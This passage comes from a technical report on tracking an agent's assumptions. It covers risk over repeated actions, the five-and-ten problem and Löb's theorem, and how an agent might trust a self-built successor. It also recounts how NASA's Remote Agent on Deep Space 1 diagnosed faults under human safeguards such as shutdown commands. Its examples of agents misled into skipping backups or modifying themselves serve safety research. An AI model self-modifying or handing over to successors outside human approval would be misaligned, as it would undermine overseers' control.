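Risk also accumulates over repeated actions. If the clean-up program has a 99.5% chance of being harmless each night, independently of other nights, and the agent gains 1 from a harmless run and loses 100 from a disaster, each run is a good bet. Over 200 nights, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The agent still gains on average if it can absorb a loss of 100. If the first disaster would close the company, the true loss is more than 100 and the agent should have set its threshold higher.

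### Probabilities on the assumptions in a label

An agent could combine conclusions better with an ATMS by assigning probabilities only to assumptions. It then reasons freely while the ATMS maintains the labels, and calculates a conclusion's probability only when it needs one. The label of "the program is harmless" now contains one environment with 200 assumptions, and multiplying their probabilities gives 13%. The risk cannot disappear along a chain of inferences, because the label still includes every assumption.

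The General Diagnostic Engine assigned probabilities to faults. Here the assumptions can also include unproved mathematical statements such as "this checker never halts", whose probabilities have to come from something like logical induction or from a record of how often similar subroutines have failed.

When a label has several environments, the agent needs the probability that at least one of them holds. Suppose the label is {A, B} and {A, C}, and each assumption is independently 90% likely. The statement has support if A holds and at least one of B and C holds, which has probability 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. Treating the two environments as independent would give 96%, which is too high because both fail if A does. With many overlapping environments, the exact calculation can take exponential time, in addition to the time needed to compute the labels.

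The result, 13%, is the probability that the agent's argument works. The probability that its conclusion is true may be higher, because the program might do no harm tonight even if one of the 200 subroutines has a fault. So 13% is a lower limit on the chance that the program is harmless. Kathryn Laskey and Paul Lehner showed around 1990 that probabilities of this kind, corrected for nogoods, match Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability in which the support for a statement and the support for its negation may add up to less than 1.

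Independence is a much bigger worry. If the 200 assumptions all depend on one shared library, they may all hold or all fail together, and the chance that all hold could be as high as 99%. It could also be zero, if at least one assumption must fail, just as one ticket in a lottery must win. *Uncertainty and Incompleteness* (Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues, 2013), another older paper put online late, uses degrees of uncertainty to choose between conflicting defaults. It combines these degrees with triangular norms, which are rules for calculating the degree of belief in "A and B" from the degrees of belief in A and in B. Three standard triangular norms give 99%, 13% and 0% for the 200 subroutines. Choosing a norm therefore means making an assumption about how the risks are related, and an agent could list that assumption with its others.

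A single probability doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A figure of 13% might come from 200 slight doubts or from one serious doubt that a single trace could resolve. The label shows the agent which it is. If the agent proves that 150 of the subroutines are sound, it can delete those assumptions and raise the figure to about 61%. If it finds a faulty subroutine, it can withdraw exactly the conclusions that assumed that subroutine was sound.

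Labels also show when two safeguards share a weakness. Suppose the agent makes a backup before it runs the clean-up program, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the agent loses the records with probability 1 in 10,000, so running the program is a good bet at stakes of 1 against 100. But if both build folder names with the same subroutine, and a fault there would ruin both, the probability is 1 in 100 and the bet is slightly worse than doing nothing. The agent can detect the shared assumption only from the labels, because the two figures of 99% are the same in either case.

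A logical inductor could in principle express how one assumption depends on another with conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the backup works if the subroutine is faulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these too behave well in the limit, but early on they may be nonsense. In their example, a logical inductor on day 17 might give a probability of 1% to one sentence and 12% to the conjunction of that sentence with a second, which makes the conditional probability 1,200%. They cap such figures at 100%, which makes the number a valid probability but no more reliable for an agent that has to act on day 17.

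## An agent that reasons about its own choice and its own proofs

The file-server agent's beliefs about the clean-up program don't affect what the program does, but the agent's conclusions about its own choice can change that choice. An agent that knows its own source code can therefore argue itself into the worse of two options, using true statements that no later discovery will overturn.

### The five-and-ten problem

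*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note, cares only about how much money it gets, and takes the $5. The agent knows its own code and the code of its simple universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. Before it chooses, it spends a long time looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default.

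We would expect the search to find nothing. But consider this statement, which we can call M:

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

In formal logic, "if A then B" means only that A is false or B is true. So if the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, even though it looks false. "If I take the $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

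The agent can prove M with the help of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem concerns theories strong enough for arithmetic, which can also describe proofs, including their own. If such a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it already proves S. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose M is provable.
2. The agent then finds the proof. According to M, $5 beats $0, so the agent takes the $5.
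3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of M is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of M is true as well.
5. So if M is provable, M is true. The agent can prove this, because steps 2 to 4 use only the two pieces of code.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent's theory proves M.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof in step 6 comes from a sentence L that refers to its own provability. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then M", and logicians have a standard way to build such sentences. Suppose L is provable. The theory then proves "if L is provable, then M". It also proves "L is provable", because a proof of L can be checked within the theory. It therefore proves M. So if L is provable, M is provable, and by step 5, M is then true. We have now proved "if L is provable, then M", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and M follows.

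The reasoning is valid and M is true, so more thought would not change the agent's mind. Retracting M would not help either, because M is neither false nor an assumption.

The mistake can also make the agent less cautious than it should be. Suppose the file-server agent can make a backup before it runs the clean-up program, or run the program straight away. If it proves "if I make a backup, the database stops", it will skip the backup. Since it never makes one, nothing contradicts the statement.

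### Attempted repairs

The default in this example favours the $10 only when the agent finds no proof, but a fairer agent can also be misled. Such an agent would accept any proof about what the two choices yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better option. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the misleading proof does not get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace the universe with a complicated one that provably pays out the same amounts, the agent finds the misleading proof first.

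An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. It normally calculates the expected value of taking the $10 by conditioning on taking it. If it is certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so conditioning on it requires dividing by zero.

Even if we make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, it may still give the $10 an unreasonable value. For example, an agent might know that it almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent does many things badly. If that is its only reason for turning left, it is still making the same mistake.

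A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about agents that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, gave an example in which an agent's beliefs satisfy all the post's consistency conditions but lead it to turn down the better bet. In the example, G is a sentence equivalent to "I give G a probability below 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. The agent can give G a probability of 0.1, be almost certain that it will choose B, and still believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, even though A is worth about 9.

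Another fix is to have the agent occasionally try every action, so that it learns what each one does. This suits repeated choices between banknotes, but it is dangerous when a mistake can't be undone, as is the testing that Oesterheld's theory requires.

### The unreliable driverless car

In *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car*, Alex Flint retells the problem as a parable. A car can take a fast route and arrive at 1pm, or a slow route and arrive at 2pm. It has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own decision procedure. The car lists all nine sentences of the form "if I take the slow route, I arrive at X, and if I take the fast route, I arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It shuffles the list, then looks for a proof of each sentence in turn, up to a million characters long. As soon as it proves one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that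 sentence.

The first sentence happens to give 2pm for the slow route and 3pm for the fast one. The car can prove that if this sentence is provable, it will take the slow route and arrive at 2pm. It will then not take the fast route, so any claim about what happens if it does is vacuously true, and the whole sentence is true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is therefore provable, so the car takes the slow route and the passenger arrives an hour late.

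A commenter objected that Löb's theorem requires a theory with no limit on the length of proofs. Flint conceded that the case with limited proof length is more delicate and pointed to work by Andrew Critch, who proved a version of the theorem for it.

Another objection led Flint to change the parable. In the original version, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world, instead of a proof of the sentence itself. The commenter pointed out that these are very different. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some sentences. Such a sentence and its negation are each consistent with the theory, so a car that accepted whatever was consistent could end up accepting both. The car also could not complete the check, because proving that a sentence is consistent with its theory would prove that the theory itself is consistent.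 By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

The same objection applies to default logic. If the agent's beliefs include arithmetic and it must first prove from them that a rule's condition is consistent, it will never apply a default rule. Reiter's definition requires only that the condition is consistent, whether or not anyone can prove it. In practice, the agent would have to rely on a stronger theory or on a search that had found no contradiction so far.

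Another commenter argued that the car had overstated its result, because it had derived "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm" only on the assumption that it takes the slow route. That is true at that point in the argument, but Löb's theorem later removes the assumption by letting the car prove which route it takes. An ATMS is designed to record dependencies of this kind, so it might catch the error.

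### Labels for two rival choices

The following test is original to this report. It treats "I take the $5" and "I take the $10" as rival assumptions called Five and Ten. The problem solver sends the ATMS these justifications:

- Five → I get $5
- Ten → I get $10
- Five and Ten → contradiction
- Five → if I take the $10, I get $0
- Ten, and "if I take the $10, I get $0" → I get $0

The fourth is the misleading inference, which is valid because Five makes "I take the $10" false. The labels are:

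| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| I get $5 | {Five} |
| I get $10 | {Ten} |
| If I take the $10, I get $0 | {Five} |
| I get $0 | None, because {Five, Ten} is a nogood |

The misleading conditional is in the database, but it holds only if the agent takes the $5. To conclude that it gets $0, the agent would have to combine the conditional with Ten. This gives the environment {Five, Ten}, which the ATMS drops as contradictory.

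Suppose the agent values each option by what follows from that option alone. It finds $5 under {Five} and $10 under {Ten}, and takes the $10. The labels block the misleading derivation because it passes through a contradiction. But if the agent searched the database for conditionals and ignored their labels, it would be misled as before.

#### When the agent predicts its own choice

The agent also has its own code. Suppose the problem solver traces that code and proves that the agent takes the $5. The proof uses no assumptions, so the label of "I take the $5" now contains the empty set. Ten contradicts a statement that needs no assumptions, so {Ten} is a nogood, and the labels change:

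| Statement | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| I get $5 | {Five} | { } (no assumptions needed) |
| I get $10 | {Ten} | None |
| If I take the $10, I get $0 | {Five} | { } (no assumptions needed) |

The agent can no longer work out what taking the $10 would yield. If it chooses the best option still consistent with the prediction, it takes the $5, which makes the prediction true.

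Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it takes the $5. If there is one, {Ten} becomes a nogood and the agent takes the $5. So if "I take the $5" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the agent had first looked for a proof that it takes the $10, it would have taken the $10 by the same argument. The labels have removed the misleading conditional, but the outcome now depends on which prediction the agent tries to prove first.

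#### Labelling the prediction

The agent could treat its prediction as uncertain. Let Rational be the assumption "I take whichever option pays more". The agent compares the two options and infers from Rational that it takes the $10. The label of that prediction contains {Rational}, so the new nogood is {Five, Rational}. The environment {Five} is still consistent, and the agent can still infer that taking the $5 would yield $5.

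This protects only predictions that depend on Rational. A prediction made by tracing the code does not depend on Rational, because the code determines the choice whether or not the choice is rational. To protect these predictions too, the agent needs to add another assumption, Code ("my decision procedure runs as written"), to every justification that relies on the procedure.

Suppose the agent then proves, using Code, that it takes the $5. The nogood is {Code, Ten}, and {Ten} alone remains consistent. The agent sets Code aside while it compares the options, finds that the $10 is worth more and takes it. A proof that the agent takes the $5 would no longer make it do so, which removes the step that Löb's theorem needs. With this label, the agent gets the five-and-ten problem right.

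The label works because someone chose to set aside the decision procedure. Deciding what to set aside is easy for a choice between banknotes but harder in other cases. Flint suggests that the car's designers wanted it to take its own programming into account, because a car that makes right turns slowly should avoid routes with many of them. Such a car has to set aside the code that chooses the route and keep the code that steers. If Code covers both, the car cannot use the fact that it is slow at right turns when it compares routes.

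Copies of the agent make the problem harder. Suppose two servers hold backups of the same records, and an identical agent manages each server. Both disks are filling up, and each agent considers deleting its own backup. The agents run the same code in the same situation, so they will make the same choice, and if one deletes its backup, both backups will disappear. An agent that holds the other's choice fixed at "keep" will miss this and conclude that deleting is safe. *Embedded Agency* asks whether one of two identical robots should reason as though it controlled both. An ATMS computes correct labels whether the designer represents the two choices with one assumption or two, so the designer can't use the labels to tell which representation is right.

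Assumption tracking therefore solves the original problem and turns the general problem into a choice about what to hold fixed. This is progress for the file-server agent on its own, because its decision procedure is a separate piece of code that nothing else on the server depends on. But a much simpler program would work just as well. Flint notes that the car could estimate the arrival time for each route and take the route with the earliest, and setting Code aside amounts to the same thing.

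### Why an agent cannot prove its own theory sound

An agent that acts on proofs also assumes that its theory is sound, meaning that whatever the theory proves is true. To prove its own theory sound, the agent would have to prove "if S is provable, S is true" for every statement S. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem for a contradiction such as "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means the theory is consistent. If the theory proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

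The agent can still use a proof it has in front of it, because it can check each step and accept the conclusion. The difficulty arises with proofs it has not seen, which it has to trust in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this matters for an agent that builds a successor. Suppose the file-server agent writes a faster version of itself to take over. The new version may act only after proving that its action keeps the records safe. The old version cannot predict which proofs the new one will find, because it is writing the new one partly to find proofs that it could not find itself. To approve the handover, the old version has to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if both versions use the same theory.

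An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. For example, we could start with arithmetic and build ten stronger theories, each adding the axiom that the one before it is sound. An agent with the strongest theory could approve a successor with the next strongest, and each successor could do the same. After ten handovers, the last agent would have only arithmetic and could not approve a replacement. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

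Testing the new version on past problems would be simpler, but *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the work, explains why it might not be enough. If each change carries an independent risk of disaster, the risks build up, as they did over 200 nightly runs of the clean-up program. Proofs avoid this because, if the axioms are true, every proof from them is correct.

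Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the obstacle in some settings, but considered the puzzle only partly solved. In the comments, Yudkowsky stressed that the approach works only because logic is monotonic. If a parent proves that its successor's proofs will be safe to act on, that result still holds after the successor learns more. An agent that reasons from retractable assumptions loses this guarantee, because a new fact may remove a conclusion that the parent's approval depended on.

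One commenter doubted that the work would matter in practice, because it covered only one of what might be billions of equally plausible models of a self-improving AI. In his announcement, Yudkowsky compares the problem to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build a chess computer, but someone who could not describe even that would be confused about the game. This is a reasonable defence of the research, though Yudkowsky also concedes by it that the results do not apply directly to any real system.

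### Soundness as a retractable assumption

If the agent can't prove its theory sound, it could assume soundness and record the assumption. The next few steps are also original to this report. Let Sound be the assumption "whatever my theory proves is true". The agent adds Sound to the justification for every conclusion that depends on a proof it has not checked itself. If one of these conclusions turns out to be false, the ATMS records a nogood that contains Sound, and the agent can withdraw Sound.

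The assumption Sound must cover only what the theory proves without it. If Sound also covered proofs that use it, the theory with Sound added would prove its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. The ATMS would still include Sound in labels like any other assumption until the problem solver derived the contradiction.

A single assumption is also too coarse, as it was for McCarthy's birds. The agent would do better with a separate assumption for each group of axioms, such as one for its model of the file system and another for its model of the network.

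Consistency is a poor guide to which of these assumptions to adopt. If the agent's theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove "my theory is consistent". Adding the opposite claim, "my theory is inconsistent", as an axiom therefore produces no contradiction, even though the claim is false. An ATMS that checked assumptions only for contradictions would never reject it. In default logic, a pair of rules that allowed either assumption would give two extensions, as in the Nixon example.

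An agent that falsely assumes its theory is inconsistent can do harm. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the agent can infer that a proof of "the clean-up program is harmless" exists. If it is allowed to run the program whenever it knows that such a proof exists, it will run the program without having found one.

As with the checker that never halts, a search can expose only one of the two possible mistakes. If the agent wrongly assumes that its theory is consistent, a long enough search will find a contradiction, but if it wrongly assumes that the theory is inconsistent, no search will refute that assumption. This asymmetry is a better reason to assume consistency than the fact that no contradiction has been found.

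### Rogers's proposal and its critics

Morgan Rogers makes a similar suggestion in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. The symbols of a formal logic have no meaning until somebody specifies what they refer to, and whether the logic is sound depends on that choice. A chess program that does not know about castling will draw false conclusions about some positions, even if it follows its rules at every step. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past.

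Rogers concludes that an agent should hold the soundness of its logic as a belief outside the logic, with less than complete certainty, and test it by experience instead of trying to prove it. When a conclusion fails, the agent can change the logic, change what the symbols refer to, or lower its confidence. It might also learn which parts of its logic are reliable in which situations. On this view the obstacle disappears, because an agent that trusts its own proofs has the same reason to trust any other proof in the same logic.

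A critic in the comments replied that this only creates a larger system. Let L be the logic, and let L′ be L together with the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L but not agents that use L′, so it cannot trust an exact copy of itself. Rogers answered that the successor's beliefs do not matter as long as it acts only on proofs in L. The critic also asked how the proposed agent would behave differently from the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had studied. Rogers had said that its reasoning would not change, and our attitude towards an agent does not make it more capable.

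The critic has the stronger argument about the theorem, which still holds under Rogers's proposal. But Rogers's arrangement is usable. If the file-server agent assumes that L is sound and restricts its successor to proofs in L, it can hand over without a contradiction. However, the successor may not act on that assumption, so it cannot approve a successor of its own in the same way.

A more practical problem with testing soundness by experience is that mistakes can do damage. The chess program learns about castling when an opponent castles, and it loses at most a game. If the file-server agent's logic treats everything in the temporary folder as temporary, the agent may discover the error by deleting a file that wasn't temporary. Even then, it has to decide which of its beliefs was wrong.

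### Belief logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the conditions under which the theorem applies to an agent's beliefs:

- The agent can form sentences that refer to themselves.
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
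- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A. Logicians call this positive introspection.

The most common logic of belief, KD45, has the last three properties, and Ahrenbach argues that any logic for humanlike agents must allow the first. KD45 also includes the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Since the agent believes every theorem, it believes this axiom, which is equivalent to "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. The usual logic of knowledge fails even more completely. It includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which by Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones.

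Ahrenbach solves this by giving up positive introspection. One of the new logics instead requires that if the agent believes A, its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows A. The other requires only that its knowledge leaves this possibility open. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger requirement that the agent believe it knows A, because this would bring back positive introspection. With either logic, the agent can believe without contradiction that its beliefs are consistent, and it doesn't have to believe that they are all true.

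This conflicts somewhat with assumption tracking, which depends on the agent knowing what it believes and why. Perlis found a similar conflict between remembering one's defaults and admitting that some are wrong. The conflict is milder here because an ATMS keeps its labels outside the agent's logic, and the agent can look up a particular belief without an axiom that it is aware of every belief it holds. A larger drawback is that these logics still assume logical omniscience, so they describe how an agent might trust itself after it has finished reasoning.

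Another approach accepts Löb's theorem and uses it. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Ahrenbach notes that the logic behind this result has no axiom that whatever is provable is true, so it describes mathematical programs better than it describes agents that deal with the outside world.

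### Trust based on expected value

Probabilities offer a different way around the obstacle. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an early attempt by Paul Christiano and others. Suppose an agent considers the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%". The sentence is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. Christiano's method lets the agent know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but never exactly. The agent gives the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30% and remains unsure which side of 30% it is on. The post reports a proof that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and it does not claim to solve the problem of trusting a successor.

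*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without proofs of soundness: an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The paper's agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, covering every observation it might make. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that the agent's reward depends only on its behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. The original plan could then already include anything that a modification would achieve. A real agent cannot plan for everything in advance, and Demski and colleagues consider the result unsatisfying because the agent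 in the proof has no later decisions to trust.

The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now.

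To show that this agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never faces such traps. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it is close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They then replace it with narrower assumptions. One, which they call faith in joint argmax, is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own best judgement as by fixing that choice now. They present the results as mathematical sketches and say the theory is far from yielding practical advice.

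The agent in these results knows that its later self will pick the best option, though it may not know which option that is. A short research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent that knows this only approximately. It finds that the error carries over to the final result without growing. If the file-server agent's faith in its later choices is wrong by up to £5,000, it might still prefer to modify itself, but it would expect to gain at most £5,000 by doing so. The note does not show that the error will shrink as the agent reasons longer.

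An ATMS could include the assumption that the new version's later choices can be trusted in the label of "it is safe to hand over to the new version". The agent could then test this assumption before the handover by giving both versions the same past decisions and comparing their answers. If the new version chose to run a program that had proved harmful, the agent could withdraw its approval while still in charge.

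## Fault diagnosis and recovery aboard Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it had launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. The Remote Agent tracked assumptions about the spacecraft's hardware.

A ground crew usually writes a spacecraft's commands in advance and sets a time for each. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, put the crew for a large planetary mission at 100 to 300 people. Outside a few critical phases, the crew usually has to step in when a fault occurs. The Remote Agent instead accepted goals, such as "thrust for at most 12 hours", and worked out the commands itself.

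*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, worked out the hardware's state and suggested repairs. If there were no repairs left to try, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and asked the planner for a new one.

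### From a wrong reading to a repair

Livingstone models a spacecraft as a set of components, each in one of several modes. On Deep Space 1, a power switch could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or "unknown". The model describes each mode's readings in rough terms, such as "current flows", instead of exact numbers. Any reading fits the "unknown" mode, so Livingstone can conclude that a part has failed in a way that nobody described.

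At each moment, Livingstone assumes a mode for every component. When the executive sends a command, Livingstone predicts the next modes and the readings they should produce. If the executive turns the camera off, for example, the switch sensor should read "off" and the current sensor should read zero. If the switch sensor still reads "on" and the current sensor still shows current, at least one assumption is wrong. Either the switch is stuck or both sensors have failed. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, the stuck switch is about a hundred times more likely, so Livingstone adopts that explanation. If the current sensor reads zero and only the switch sensor still reads "on", a faulty switch sensor is the more likely explanation.

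Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, explain that the search tests combinations of changes, most probable first, and uses conflicts, as the General Diagnostic Engine did, to skip those that cannot be right. They tried seven faults on a simulated Saturn probe with 80 components. For each fault, Livingstone tested 4 to 16 combinations and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation.

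Livingstone uses the same search to choose a repair, but ranks the options by penalty. Fuel on the simulated probe could reach an engine through latch valves, which open and close repeatedly, or pyro valves, which fire only once. If one engine overheats, the repair with the lowest penalty switches to the other engine and fires as few pyro valves as possible. A designer can therefore discourage irreversible actions by giving them high penalties. But Livingstone ranks diagnoses only by probability, so it does not search more thoroughly for a rival explanation when a mistake would do more harm.

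### An ITMS instead of an ATMS

Brian Williams had built the General Diagnostic Engine with de Kleer on an ATMS, but Livingstone used an incremental truth maintenance system (ITMS), a variant of the older logical truth maintenance system (LTMS). Like Doyle's system, an LTMS works with one set of assumptions at a time.

*Fast Context Switching in Real-Time Propositional Reasoning* (Nayak and Williams, 1997) introduced the ITMS, which was designed to make changing the set of assumptions faster. Suppose Livingstone replaces the assumption "the switch is on" with "the switch is stuck on". Current flows in both cases. An LTMS first removes everything that depended on the old assumption, including "current flows", and then derives "current flows" again from the new one. The ITMS adds the new assumption first, so "current flows" already has other support when the old assumption is removed. According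 to the 1998 University of Washington lecture slide *ITMS = Incremental LTMS*, the ITMS often brought an 80% improvement and was slower in only 4 of 387 cases, by at most 5%.

Muscettola and colleagues considered the exponential computation required for ATMS labels unworkable on a spacecraft, and Livingstone needed only a few likely solutions anyway. They thought Livingstone was about as fast as the best diagnosis programs that used a restricted ATMS, though they had no precise comparison.

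The ITMS also used a quick form of inference that can miss contradictions. Muscettola and colleagues considered it sufficient because their models ran from causes to effects with few loops, so a handful of extra rules could fill any gaps. Livingstone's uncertainty was therefore mostly about the hardware, with little about what its own knowledge implied, which was a problem for the file-server agent.

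### The two runs in May 1999

The team had planned a 12-hour rehearsal and a six-day run. Deep Space 1's managers then ruled out switching the camera off and limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so the team wrote a two-day version. An unrelated fault on 6 May put the spacecraft into a safe state and took about a week to clear, which left no time for the rehearsal.

Because real hardware might not fail during the experiment, the team fed the agent false readings that matched four failures. The agent could not tell these readings from real ones. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a statement from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission, lists all four failures.

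| Date | Simulated fault | Diagnosis and response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Found that the camera would not switch off, and made a new plan that allowed for the power it used |
| 21 May | Electronics unit not responding | Identified the unit and reset it |
| 21 May | Sensor giving a false reading | Blamed the sensor and not the device it measured |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

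In the thruster test, Livingstone could only narrow the fault to one of two valves. The new control mode worked whichever valve was stuck, so a wrong guess would have done no harm. An agent that cannot tell which of its assumptions is false can sometimes find an action that is safe either way.

JPL counts the agent as controlling the spacecraft for 29 hours in the first run and six in the second. About nine of the 29 hours came after engineers noticed that the agent had stopped following its plan. Bernard and colleagues list the software as switched on for 38 hours in the first run, including several hours before the scenario began.

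The agent met 70% of its objectives by the end of the first run and the rest in the second. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, lists all 13 objectives, such as making a new plan after a failure. The agent could meet each objective by succeeding once, so the score of 100% does not measure reliability.

The system handled all four faults, but this is weak evidence that it could handle faults in general, because the team had chosen the four in advance and practised them on the ground. Even if the team had drawn them at random, a system that could handle only half of all faults would pass such a test one time in sixteen. Nobody tested conventional fault-protection software on the same faults, and it might also have reset the unit or changed thrusters.

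The flight is better evidence about speed. Livingstone and the executive together used about 20% of Deep Space 1's 20 MHz processor. Planning was much slower. Each plan of 15 to 25 activities took 50 to 90 minutes to produce, which is fast enough for a long cruise but too slow for an emergency.

### The engine that stayed on

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, engineers noticed that the agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers sent low-level commands to the executive to gather information, then ended the run.

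They found the cause by late afternoon. Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were exchanging signals inside the executive. The code lacked a "critical section", a stretch that one thread must finish before another can interfere. If the wrong thread acted first, each would wait for the other indefinitely. JPL reports that this had not happened in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

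None of the assumptions Livingstone tracked covered this fault. Its model included hardware such as switches, sensors, valves and thrusters, but not the executive's threads. The "unknown" mode did not help because it applies only to components in the model. Livingstone also had no discrepancy to explain, because its model predicted that the engine would keep thrusting until the executive sent a command to stop, and the executive sent none.

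In JPL's statement, one of the developers says that the Remote Agent itself listed possible reasons for the bug. The technical reports instead credit engineers who read the telemetry. The telemetry showed that the agent was still running and had not abandoned the plan, so the engineers could tell that plan execution had stopped in some unexpected way.

The fault was much closer to the file-server agent's problem than anything Livingstone diagnosed. The programmers had the executive's complete source code but had not worked out from it that a deadlock was possible. Bernard and colleagues say their tests had concentrated on the hardware models and exercised the reasoning programs only as a side effect. They recommend checking the logic of those programs with formal methods, which prove properties of code instead of sampling its behaviour.

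A wider model might have caught the deadlock. If Livingstone had treated "the executive is carrying out the plan" as one more assumption and predicted from the plan when the engine should stop, the engine's continued thrust would have contradicted that assumption. But Livingstone made its repairs through the executive, which had locked up, so the assumption would have been useful only with a monitor that had its own way of stopping the engine. Similarly, if the file-server agent freezes halfway through a clean-up, its records of what it assumed will not stop the program it has started.

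A second fault appeared on 21 May. While the ion engine was starting up, a message about its state was lost between the spacecraft's ordinary software and the agent. The monitors did not resend their values periodically, so the agent's information about the engine stayed out of date. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages but had left the problem outside the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and the agent finished the run.

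Livingstone could use its model to attribute a bad reading to a failed sensor, but the model was built on the assumption that messages arrived. So the agent handled all four simulated hardware faults, but the two unplanned faults were both in software and outside the model. Bernard and colleagues add that even the parts within a model could interact badly, because different people might have built them on conflicting implicit assumptions.

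### The safeguards around the agent

The Remote Agent never had sole responsibility for the spacecraft. A single command, from the ground or from the ordinary fault-protection software, would shut it down. The team set the agent to react to a fault slightly sooner than that software did. If the agent did not fix the fault quickly enough, the ordinary software would end the experiment and take over the recovery.

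As further precautions, the team gave the agent control of only some of the equipment and a model that allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the sun. Specialists in each subsystem reviewed the commands it had issued in ground tests, and the team watched the flight around the clock. Livingstone also monitored some switches that the agent did not control, so that it could request an abort of the experiment if the power system entered a state the team had not planned for. This is one of the few places where the agent tracked an assumption about the limits of its own competence.

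The team kept other assumptions true by restricting the flight. As the start of the experiment approached, a review board turned down 18 of 66 proposed software changes because there was not enough time to test them. Where it could, the team avoided situations in which a known bug would matter. For example, tests showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and the team wrote a procedure for that case.

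The team faced a similar choice after the deadlock. They had a correction ready within hours and tested it overnight, together with a new six-hour scenario. The project's managers accepted the scenario but refused the correction because it had not been tested enough. They flew the faulty code again, judging from experience on the ground that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, although that experience had not led them to expect the first one. They also had a tested procedure for carrying on if it did recur, which was a better reason for going ahead because it limited the damage if their assumption was wrong.

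Engineers noticed the engine's unexpected behavior, diagnosed the fault and ended the first run. The truth maintenance system contributed to the four planned diagnoses but played no part in ending that run safely.

### Several hypotheses on Earth Observing-1

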